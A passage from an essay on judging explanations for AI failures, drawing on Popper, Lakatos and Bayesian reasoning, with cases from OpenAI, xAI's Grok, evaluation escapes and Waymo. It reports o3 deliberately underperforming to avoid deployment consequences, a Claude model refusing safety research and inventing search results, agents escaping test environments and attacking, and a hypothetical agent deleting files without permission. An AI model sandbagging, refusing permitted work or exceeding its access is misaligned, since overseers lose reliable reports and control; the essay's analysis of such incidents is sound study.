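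For GPT-5.5, OpenAI fell back on an instruction in Codex's prompt. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it. In training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples that contained creature words.

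OpenAI calls the Nerdy reward the "root cause" of the goblin habit. Its evidence makes the reward a very likely contributing cause, but doesn't show how much of the habit the reward explains. A controlled retraining run could measure this, but OpenAI doesn't report one. Such a run could train four versions from one checkpoint, with and without the Nerdy reward and with and without the creature examples. It would show how much each contributed and whether mentions of goblins still increased without either. OpenAI's repair removed both at once, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, that won't show which change was responsible.

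#### Evidence from outside OpenAI

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, confirming from its own traffic that GPT models had used such words more over time. Arena had not instructed the models to avoid them. This is independent evidence of the increase, but not of its cause.

The post's author also ran a few prompts ten times per model. When asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. The author took the results as evidence against a training explanation and leaned towards one based on coding personas. Ten trials are far too few to support this, because with no mentions in ten, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 26 per cent. The prompts were also poorly suited to detecting the habit, which was using goblins as metaphors in answers about other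 subjects.

Another commentary, *the goblins are the paperclips*, points out that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single, searchable noun. It predicts that most leaks from one training condition to another will be less obvious, such as a change in how often a model calls its tools. A habit of judging files by their names would also be less obvious. To find when it began, the developer of the office agent's model would have to give every checkpoint the same folders and count how often each one opened a file before deleting it.

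## Telling an explained exception from an ad hoc rescue

Once the office agent's company can explain why the agent deleted the contracts, it has to decide how much of its safety claim to keep. An *explained exception* is a failure traced to a factor supported by evidence other than the failure itself, so the company can keep the claim with a stated limit. An *ad hoc rescue* is an assumption added only to protect a claim from a failure, with no independent support and no new testable prediction. The statement "the agent deletes contracts only when their names resemble those of drafts" describes an explained exception once the reruns and the tests on new folders support it. If an executive had simply thought of it the morning after the complaint, it would be an ad hoc rescue until there was such evidence, even if it were true.

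Duhem argued that logic alone doesn't settle which belief to give up after a failed prediction. Later philosophers tried to work out which choices are reasonable, and an investigator can turn their answers into practical tests.

### Popper on stratagems

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he acknowledged that a defender can always avoid a refutation by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, correcting the measuring instrument or saying that the critic hasn't mastered the theory. Popper called such moves "conventionalist stratagems". After an AI incident, the company can make similar moves by saying that some unusual condition interfered, that the agent did less than the log shows, or that the customer didn't understand the product.

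Popper couldn't object to these moves on logical grounds, so he proposed rules of conduct. One was that an auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system easier to refute. *Popper vs Conventionalism* (Forrester, 2017) reproduces a further rule that when someone has rescued a system with a stratagem, scientists should test the system again and be prepared to reject it.

By the first rule, "only when the names resemble those of drafts" is a good addition to the company's claim, because a single deleted contract with an unrelated name would count against it. But the company shouldn't add "only in unusual circumstances", since it can call any folder unusual after the agent has deleted its contents.

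### Neptune and Vulcan

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists protect their theories all the time and are often right to. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* describes his view that a research programme has a hard core of laws that scientists won't give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when predictions fail. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true, and degenerating if the revisions only patch up old failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls this a radical revision of Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

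Astronomy has an example of each outcome. By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier worked out where the planet should be and wrote to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted position.

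In 1859, Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by an amount astronomers later put at 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen it cross the Sun, and two observers reported it during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without a new planet.

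Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to save Newton's theory of gravity. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could look for the planets, and they found Neptune but not Vulcan. Vulcan was a mistake but not an ad hoc rescue, at least until its supporters began making excuses for the failed searches. An investigator therefore has to judge an explanation by the results of checking it, since neither its form nor whether the person who proposed it had something to protect shows whether it is good.

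In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) also imagined an astronomer who makes one excuse after another for Newton's theory. He finds a planet off its predicted path and blames an unseen neighbouring planet. No telescope can find the neighbour, so he says that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no dust, so he says that a magnetic field has upset the satellite's instruments. Each excuse is testable and fails, but none of the failures forces him to give up Newton's theory. Someone who judged each excuse only on its own merits would therefore keep funding his research.

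### Rescues that proved right

Following these rules can also mean rejecting a true hypothesis. In the 1920s, physicists studying beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron, found that some of the energy was missing. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy isn't always conserved. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that a particle nobody had ever detected was carrying away the missing energy. He called this a desperate remedy and feared that no experiment would find the particle. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particle, now called the neutrino, in 1956.

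Popper himself misjudged the contraction hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz. After experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, they proposed that moving objects shrink by exactly the amount needed to hide the effect. Popper gave this as an example of an unsatisfactory auxiliary hypothesis. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it had testable consequences of its own, and that an experiment published in 1932 had already counted against its simple form. The contraction is also part of Einstein's relativity, which explains it differently.

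Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that explaining away contrary evidence with ad hoc auxiliary assumptions can follow from purely rational principles, though people often attribute it to motivated reasoning. Someone with good reasons for a central belief and weak reasons for the assumptions around it should blame the assumptions first.

"Ad hoc" is best taken to describe the evidence for an explanation at a particular time, not whether the explanation is true. The company can propose an explanation that nobody has tested, but it can't treat its safety claim as intact until somebody has tested that explanation. Physicists could wait 26 years to detect the neutrino because nobody was relying on it in the meantime, whereas the company's customers are still giving the agent access to their files.

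### Laws with exceptions

Outside physics, nearly every useful generalisation has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) discusses how to understand statements that hold only "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). One of its examples is "birds can fly", which is false if read strictly. Read as "birds can fly unless something interferes", it risks meaning only that birds can fly except when they can't. Safety claims have the same problem. A single unauthorised deletion falsifies "the agent never deletes files without permission", but adding "under normal conditions" may make the claim impossible to refute.

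One solution is to list the interfering factors. The encyclopedia calls a clause that does so *definite*, and one that excludes all interference without listing it *indefinite*. For "birds fly", the list would include penguins, clipped wings and oil spills, and would never end. The company doesn't need a complete list, because its claim already allows for a small rate of failure. It only needs to name the factors that raise the rate substantially.

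Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, divide cases that conflict with a generalisation into counter-examples, errors and exceptions. If people say that a school can be reached only by bus or train and Bob arrives by car, Bob is a counter-example and the generalisation is false. If every student has a unique card number but Alice's record shows someone else's, the record is an error. If students have no salary but Eve is a doctoral student with a bursary, the generalisation and the report about Eve are both correct, and Eve is an exception. In the office agent's case, a log that recorded a deletion when the agent had only renamed a file would be an error. Calling the deletion an exception requires a justification for excluding it, because Sacco and colleagues define an exception as an individual *justifiably* excluded from a generalisation.

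Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a standard for that justification in 1995. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, they compared an "other things being equal" clause to a cheque. Anyone who asserts a law with such a clause promises to explain every failure of the law by citing a factor independent of it, and if they can't, "the cheque was no good to begin with." The factor has to explain something besides the failure, so that the failure isn't the only evidence for it.

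The line in the office agent's system prompt about making few tool calls meets this standard. Anyone can read the line, and it also explains why the agent finishes other jobs quickly and rarely opens attachments. The explanation "a momentary lapse" wouldn't meet the standard if the missing contracts were the only evidence of a lapse.

Critics found that the standard accepts too many claims. John Earman and John Roberts considered the supposed law that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A wooden ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is plenty of independent evidence for molecular structure, so the supposed law meets the standard. Gerhard Schurz showed that on this account "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" can also count as true, because something always explains the absence of a kangaroo. There is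 still no evidence that being spherical has something to do with conducting. Besides explaining every deletion, the company therefore needs positive evidence that its agent avoids deletions where the excuse doesn't apply.

Schurz also objected that the standard demands too much, because it assumes that every failure has a deterministic cause. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so there may be no cause that distinguishes a run with a deletion from the runs without one. An honest company would then report the deletion as a failure that its failure rate allows for, rather than look for an excuse.

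### The price of blaming the set-up

Probability theory can be used to divide the blame. Michael Strevens considers a claim C and an independent auxiliary assumption A, and a result that refutes only their conjunction (*The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, 2001). Let C be "the agent, configured as the company describes, rarely deletes files without permission", and let A be "the company's release process runs the configuration the company describes". For simplicity, suppose the loss of the contracts shows that C and A can't both be true.

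The claim can now be true only if A is false, which had a probability of P(C)(1 − P(A)) beforehand. Everything except "both true" is still possible, and that had a probability of 1 − P(C)P(A). Dividing the first by the second gives

P(C | not both) = P(C)(1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(C)P(A))

Swapping C and A gives the new probability of the auxiliary. If the company was 90 per cent sure of its claim, the results depend heavily on how sure it was of its release process.

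| P(A) before the failure | P(C) after, from 0.9 | P(A) after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

If a company always doubted its release process, it can blame a failure on that process and lose little confidence in the agent. It can't do this if it had called the process 99 per cent reliable, because the agent is then far more likely to be at fault.

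If the company says after the incident that the process was never very good, it must also lower its earlier confidence in the agent, because that confidence came from a test that relied on the same process. Suppose that, before the test, the company gave C a probability of 0.5. If the process works, a good agent is certain to pass and a bad one passes 10 per cent of the time. If the process doesn't work, the test ran some other configuration, which would have passed whether or not the agent was good. With P(A) at 0.99, a pass raises C from 0.5 to 0.90, the company's original confidence. With P(A) at 0.5, a pass raises it only to 0.65, and the lost contracts then reduce it to 0.48.

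If independent evidence, such as a change log, shows that the release process broke *after* the test, the failure no longer counts against the agent and C returns to about 0.9. If the log shows that the process was already broken during the test, C returns only to 0.5, because the pass no longer counts in the agent's favor either.

Strevens's formula applies only when the failure bears on C and A solely by ruling out their conjunction. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that real evidence is seldom so tidy. Suppose C and A both start at 0.9, and a deletion rules out their conjunction but is otherwise five times as likely under a wrong configuration as under the right one, whether or not C is true. The probability of C would then fall to 0.76 instead of 0.47. The formula also doesn't supply the starting probabilities. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*,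 argues that the Bayesian approach fails to settle which hypothesis is to blame, though scientists often manage to settle it in practice. That seems right about incidents, where the company and its angry customer are unlikely to agree on P(A). The formula is still useful for catching a company that uses one value of P(A) to advertise the test and another to excuse the failure.

### Five tests for an excuse

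Investigators should first ask whether someone could have found the factor without knowing about the failure, for example from change logs, file permissions or dated prompts. Ideally, the person searching these records doesn't know which day the failure happened, because someone who knows the date will find something odd about that day.

The next test is to write down a prediction before anyone checks it, as Le Verrier did in his letter to Berlin. For the office agent, the company could record that the agent will delete at least a tenth of look-alike contracts and fewer than 1 in 1,000 others, and then run it on the new folders. OpenAI's account of the goblins had checkable consequences, such as a fall in mentions once the Nerdy personality was gone. A prediction made afterwards is weaker evidence, because the company can choose whichever one came true.

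The revised claim also has to state its limit in terms that customers can apply before anything goes wrong. For example, a customer can tell whether a folder is shared but not whether it is "atypical". The claim should also state how much of customers' work the limit excludes. If 40 per cent of tasks involve shared folders, a claim that excludes them covers only 60 per cent of tasks, and the company shouldn't keep advertising it as though it covered them all.

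Honest investigators probably go wrong most often by examining the passes less closely than the failures. Suppose an investigator has ten kinds of oddity in mind, such as a long file path or a slow server, and each turns up independently in 20 per cent of all runs. About 89 per cent of runs will contain at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the investigator can confirm an oddity in nearly every failure, even if none of them causes failures. An oddity explains something only if it is more common among the failures than among the passes, or if removing it changes the failure rate. Examining the passes can also reveal that some runs were wrongly counted as passes. For example, a fault in the logging script that made one deletion look worse than it was may also have hidden other deletions.

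Finally, someone should keep count of earlier excuses. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.9, and the company blames each of three failures on a different auxiliary that it had considered 90 per cent reliable. If nobody confirms any of the excuses, Strevens's formula lowers the claim's probability to 0.47, then 0.08, then less than 0.01. If investigators confirm all three, the claim about the agent survives, but the company has learned that its auxiliaries fail much more often than it thought and should use a lower P(A) from then on.

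### Grok's system prompt

xAI gave several explanations of its chatbot's conduct in 2025. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May, after the "white genocide" replies, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the replies around the clock. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it said had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model.

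These explanations have good independent evidence. People can read a system prompt, and users had found the February instruction before xAI explained it. By publishing its prompts, xAI also made later explanations easier for outsiders to check. The July explanation had better support, because xAI said it had run experiments to find which instructions were responsible. It named several, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Those experiments were counterfactual reruns, although xAI's statement gave no rates.

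The claim that the cause was independent of the model is weaker. None of the lines xAI quoted is an instruction to praise Hitler. The instructions may have been necessary for those posts but not enough to produce them in every model. xAI could test this by giving the same lines and user posts to earlier versions of Grok and other companies' models. If the others were rude but not antisemitic, something about this model contributed as well. If they all praised Hitler, xAI's explanation would look much stronger.

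Repeated excuses weaken some claims more than others. The first two explanations blamed a person who had bypassed the proper process and the third blamed an update, so this wasn't one excuse repeated, and all three could be true. But a reader of the February explanation who was 99 per cent sure that nobody could change Grok's prompt without review should have been much less sure by the middle of May. Three failures in under six months are also hard to reconcile with any claim that Grok was under reliable control as people used it on X, where the system included the prompt and the upstream code as well as the weights. A claim about the weights alone might survive.

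### Misconfigured evaluations

A "misconfigured evaluation" was the explanation for incidents in 2026 at Anthropic, Meta and Google. An evaluation is misconfigured when its set-up differs from what its designers intended, for example when a test environment that should be sealed has a working internet connection. Such a fault usually leaves independent traces in network settings and logs, so this explanation can easily pass the first test, but it is harder to determine how much it explains.

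In Bouke's terms, an open network connection explains why the model's attempt succeeded, but not why the model tried. Leaving a shop unlocked helps cause a burglary, but the police can't learn anything about the burglar from the lock.

Some misconfigurations can explain the attempt too. If evaluators tell a model that every machine it can reach is a practice target, but the network includes real machines, a model that attacks them may be following its instructions as it understood them. If this explanation is right, the model should stop trying to reach outside machines when the instructions state the true scope. It should also break off, or at least hesitate, when it finds signs that a target is real, such as customers' records. Evaluators can test both predictions in a sealed copy of the environment that simulates the outside machines. If the model carries on after working out that the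 target is real, the misconfiguration explains how it reached the target but not why it continued.

In the Hugging Face incident, security flaws explained how OpenAI's agents got out, but both investigations needed a different explanation for why the agents attacked.

Blaming the evaluation also hurts a developer, because it casts doubt on other safety results from evaluations that the same people set up. Equal scrutiny would mean also checking the runs that passed in similar environments. A model may have passed because it never tried to leave the test environment, or because it tried and the network happened to be closed. Only the second model would have failed under the misconfiguration, but both would get the same result on a test that records effects and not attempts.

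One company's mistake is some evidence about how often evaluation environments differ from their designers' intentions, and therefore about the P(A) that any developer should use. It isn't evidence about another company's model, so adding the three companies' incidents together and holding the total against each of them would be unfair.

### "The model was confused"

Researchers often find that a model caught doing something alarming had misunderstood its situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases with benign explanations, and some hold up well. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in the real results. This looked like deception to protect its developer. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model), which it had been trained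 to ignore. That training is documented and explains the model's behaviour in many other tasks, so it is the kind of independent factor that Pietroski and Rey required. The explanation is only partly reassuring, since a user would still have received invented results.

In another case, an experiment supports the explanation. Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one tool, and it broke that instruction when the tool was corrupted. Singh found that the behaviour disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool didn't work. A third explanation is more tentative. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI systems. Anthropic looked into similar cases and found that the model may have mistaken the requests for attempts to get round its safeguards. If so, it should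 also refuse requests on harmless subjects that have the same suspicious features, which could be tested.

The post collects these cases to persuade readers that alarming behaviour often has an innocent cause, so the cases can't show how often it does. Confusion is also a convenient excuse, because it fits almost any bad action and a developer can nearly always find wording that would have been clearer.

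The argument over OpenAI's o3 is the best test of the excuse so far. Aditya and Gerson found that o3 stopped deliberately failing an arithmetic test when they clarified what the user wanted, and wrote that unclear instructions fully explained its behaviour. Bronson Schoen, who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, disagreed. That paper studied o3 in a similar test and concluded that it was at least partly avoiding consequences for its deployment or its abilities. Schoen argued that if o3 had simply mistaken a warning in the documentation for an instruction to do badly, it should have done badly whatever the warning was about. But o3 answered normally when the stated consequence of a high score was an updated spreadsheet, lost points or a change in EU regulation.

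Aditya and Gerson's side replied that the test's prompt began by saying the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. They argued that only a warning about deployment would clash with that sentence and so confuse the model. They said that removing the sentence and varying the consequences again would settle the question. Schoen already had results of this kind, from 200 runs of each version. Across seven wordings of the prompt, o3 never underperformed to a statistically significant degree for any of the four control consequences. It still did so for other consequences, under many of the wordings that left out the sentence about deployment.

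Aditya and Gerson accepted that these results met the objection, and said they regretted the word "fully". They had stated in advance which result would count against them, which few people do when defending an explanation. Schoen claimed only that *some* of o3's deliberate failure came from avoiding the consequences. Aditya and Gerson kept their explanation of the same behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which Schoen hadn't studied closely, but agreed that varying the consequences would be worth trying on R1 too.

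Schoen also objected more generally that some combination of edits will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, even in a model deliberately trained to misbehave, so the disappearance shouldn't reassure anyone much. The reply was that nobody had searched for an edit that worked. Aditya and Gerson had designed two edits to clarify the user's intent without telling the model to do its best, developed them on R1, and then used them in their first attempt on o3. That is a fair defence against the charge of searching, but an investigation that stopped there would still have cleared o3 too early.

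An investigation method that has so far mostly attributed failures to honest mistakes should be tested on a model known to have acted badly on purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and one by mistake, and testing whether investigators can tell them apart. The researchers tried a rough version with a payment task. They told one model to repay a friend at an address containing "thompson", but also gave it secret instructions to send money to a nearly identical address containing "thompsom". They gave the other model only the honest task, then changed every "thompson" in its record to "thompsom". Both records end with money going to the wrong address. If an investigator concludes that both models were confused, that conclusion is not evidence of an honest mistake, because the investigator would reach it either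 way.

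## How far a failure, and then a repair, should change the estimated risk

Even a well-supported explanation doesn't show how often the office agent deletes files without permission. The agent's company needs a new estimate of this rate for the agent that failed, and another for the agent after repair.

### How much one failure changes the estimate

A simple way to make the estimate is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every deletion rate p from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After r failures in n independent trials, the probability density of p is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, and its average is

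(r + 1)/(n + 2)

After 1,000 clean tests, the estimated risk is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. How far a failure should change that estimate depends on how many uses came before it and whether the company counts its tests as evidence about the risk in use.

| Record in use | Estimate if the tests count fully | Estimate if the tests are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| No uses yet | 0.10% | 50% |
| One deletion in the first 10 uses | 0.20% | 17% |
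| One deletion in the first 10,000 uses | 0.018% | 0.020% |

If the tests count, one deletion in 10 uses doubles the estimate, but one deletion in 10,000 uses lowers it to less than a fifth of its old value, because the other 9,999 uses were clean. The deletion is still evidence of higher risk, since the estimate would have been half as high, at 0.009 per cent, if all 10,000 uses had been clean.

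Whether the company considers its tests relevant can affect the estimated risk far more than the deletion does. After 10 uses, deciding that the tests were irrelevant multiplies the estimate by 84. After 10,000 uses, that decision hardly changes the estimate, because the company has enough evidence from real use to do without the tests.

Few companies will be certain either way. Suppose this one was 90 per cent sure before release that its mock document stores were a good guide to real ones. The chance of one deletion in 10 uses was about 1 per cent if they were and 9 per cent if they weren't, so the company's confidence in the tests should drop to 49 per cent. Weighting the two columns by 49 and 51 per cent gives an estimated risk of 8.6 per cent. Before release, the company should have estimated about 5 per cent despite the thousand clean results, because of its 10 per cent doubt about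 the tests.

Those figures are high partly because a uniform prior implies that an untested agent will, on average, delete files in half its tasks, which nobody believes. A company with experience of similar agents might start from an average of 1 per cent, held as firmly as if it had already seen 98 clean trials. After one deletion in 10 uses, its estimate would be 1.8 per cent if it ignored the tests as irrelevant and 0.18 per cent if it counted them, still a tenfold difference.

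The tests may also be relevant to some tasks and not to others. Suppose reruns have shown that shared folders contribute to deletions. Suppose also that only 20 of the 1,000 tests involved a shared folder, but all 10 uses did. The estimate for shared folders is then 2/32, or about 6 per cent, while the estimate for other folders stays at 0.1 per cent.

### Counting trials after a repair

Suppose the company changes the agent so that it opens files before treating them as duplicates. It wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the repaired agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 task in 1,000. If it treats the repaired agent as a new system, the rule of three says that about 3,000 clean trials are enough. If it keeps the old failure in the record, it has to find the n for which

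(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

when p is 0.001. The left-hand side is the chance of at most one failure in n trials. The answer is about 4,740 trials in all, so if the deletion came on the tenth use after 1,000 tests, the company needs about 3,730 more clean trials.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examined the same choice for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, with 99 per cent confidence. Starting from a uniform prior, showing this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, the regulator's idea was to have the fault removed and repeat the original test. The regulator thought this was cautious because the software's earlier successes would not count.

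Littlewood and Wright also pointed out that the failure is not counted against the software. An early failure suggests poor workmanship or an overly complex design, so the next test should be harder. If the failure is counted, the software needs 6,635 demands in all, so a failure on the 1,000th demand means 5,635 more. Repeating the same test is also risky, because software that never improves will eventually pass by luck. An office agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the company keeps resubmitting it, it is more likely than not to have passed at least once by the fourteenth attempt.

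Keeping the failure in the record can require less further testing than starting a new record after the repair. For the reactor software, this happens if the failure comes after the 2,033rd demand. For the office agent, the two policies require equal further testing if the failure comes at about the 1,750th trial. If the deletion came on the 10,000th use, the combined record would already meet the target, and the company wouldn't have to test the repaired agent at all. That would be wrong, because the agent's prompt or weights have just changed.

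Littlewood and Wright preferred to set the target as a probability that the system will run for a given period without failing. This is what a regulator wants to know, and a 99 per cent bound still leaves a 1 per cent chance that the failure rate is higher, possibly much higher. Starting from a uniform prior, the chance of m further tasks without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) after n clean trials. If one of the n trials failed, the chance is n(n + 1)/((n + m)(n + m + 1)). After 3,000 clean trials, the office agent has a 75 per cent chance of completing its next 1,000 tasks without an unauthorised deletion. With one failure in the record, it needs about 6,470 trials in all for the same chance. Under this rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the original test, however late the failure occurs.

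None of these calculations assumes that the repair improved anything. Littlewood and Wright defended this with evidence that software faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they add to the failure rate, so the fault just removed may have contributed very little to it. They also admitted that their model isn't cautious enough in one respect, because it doesn't allow for a repair that introduces a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount.

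This is a bigger problem for language models, because a new prompt or more training can change how an agent handles every task. For example, swapping labels in OLMo 2's training data also made the model worse at maths. A short run of ordinary tasks will expose a severe new fault. An agent that now fails 1 task in 20 has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks cleanly, but one that fails 1 in 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance. A cautious company could require both 3,000 clean trials of the repaired version and whatever total the old failure implies.

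### What a verified cause adds

Knowing the cause lets the company run its trials on the most informative tasks. Suppose its experiments have confirmed that the agent deletes contracts whose names resemble those of drafts, and that such contracts come up in 1 task in 100. If the repaired agent handles 300 of these tasks without a deletion, the upper bound on its deletion rate for them is about 1 per cent. This cause can then account for deletions in at most about 1 task in 10,000 overall. The company would need about 30,000 trials on ordinary tasks to support the same bound.

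Evidence about the cause can also justify a less pessimistic prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. They worried that people who pick a convenient prior may assume more than they mean to. In their method, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

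For the office agent, the company might defend a probability θ that the repair has completely removed this cause of deletions, and nothing more. If the repair didn't work, let y be the deletion rate that remains in look-alike folders. After n clean trials there, the estimated rate is

(1 − θ)y(1 − y)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − y)ⁿ)

The failure rate y that gives the highest risk estimate after n clean trials is close to 1/n. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the trials, and a much lower one would add little to the risk. After 300 clean trials, the estimate is at most 0.013 per cent if θ, the prior probability that the failure rate is zero, is 0.9, and at most 0.09 per cent if θ is 0.5. A uniform prior gives 0.33 per cent. If the company can't defend any value of θ above zero, the method gives no useful limit.

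The 90 per cent has to come from evidence other than the 300 trials, such as reruns of the original incident with and without the repair. The trials also have to be reasonably independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may be correlated, such as trials on 300 folders generated from a few templates.

Verifying one cause doesn't rule out others. The agent may also delete files because it interprets "tidy" as permission to delete them, and the errors caused by look-alike names may have hidden this. So after the repair, the company has to track the total number of deletions as well as the number due to the repaired cause.

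### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made a repair that the public has since been able to see in use. Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an evaluation after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta. In its opening note, NHTSA (2025) reasoned that because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, similar incidents had very probably happened already. This was correct, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 between 19 August and 14 November.

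Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a release of 20 August that changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company validated a fix, installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall in December. Waymo said the behaviour had caused no collisions.

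The explanation is specific and rests on a dated change that Waymo could identify independently of the violations. But Waymo linked only 12 citations to this behaviour, so the explanation can account for at most 12 of Austin's 19 violations. Some of the rest must have had another cause, or one that Waymo hadn't identified.

The violations continued after the repair. School Transportation News reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo maintained its updates had "meaningfully improved" its cars' behaviour around school buses. The drop from 19 violations in three months to five in the next two is weak evidence of this improvement. If schools were closed for about three weeks of the later period, the rate fell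 only from about 1.5 to 0.9 per school week. With no real change, chance would produce a drop at least that large nearly one time in five. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed.

Pickford, of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver does. But the same software drives every car in the fleet, so one uncorrected fault can recur in any of them.

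At least one later violation had a different cause from the one Waymo repaired. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Better software for judging whether the car was in the way wouldn't have prevented this. The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

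In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

The repair may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and much more time has passed since. If the repair halved the rate of incidents and the later period was four times as long, two-thirds of the incidents would still come after the repair. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of school buses that Waymo's cars met in each period and the cause of each incident.

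Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If Austin's winter rate had continued, that district alone would have recorded more than a dozen violations in the school weeks since then. Waymo's handling of school buses has probably improved, unless its cars now meet far fewer of them or the district has become less likely to cite the cars. The November repair may not be the cause, because Waymo may have made other changes since then, including to its remote assistance.

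### Spillover to other claims

The cause of the later incidents also affects how much to trust Waymo's cars in other situations. If the cars were still driving on because their software classified them as blocking the bus, Waymo had validated a repair that didn't work, and every repair it validated by the same method becomes more doubtful. If remote assistants were giving the cars wrong answers, the validation may have been sound. The doubt would then extend only to other situations in which a car requests help.

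Suppose the office agent's company also claims that the agent doesn't overwrite files, email them to the wrong client or change who can open them. It gave each of its four claims a probability of 50 per cent before testing and 90 per cent afterwards, and all the tests used the same mock document stores. If investigators find that the mock stores were a poor guide to real ones, the probability of each claim goes back to 50 per cent, even though customers have seen only one of them fail. If the four are otherwise independent, the chance that they are all true drops from 66 to 6 per cent. If the fault was instead in the delete tool, the other three claims can stay at 90 per cent, provided they don't depend on that tool.

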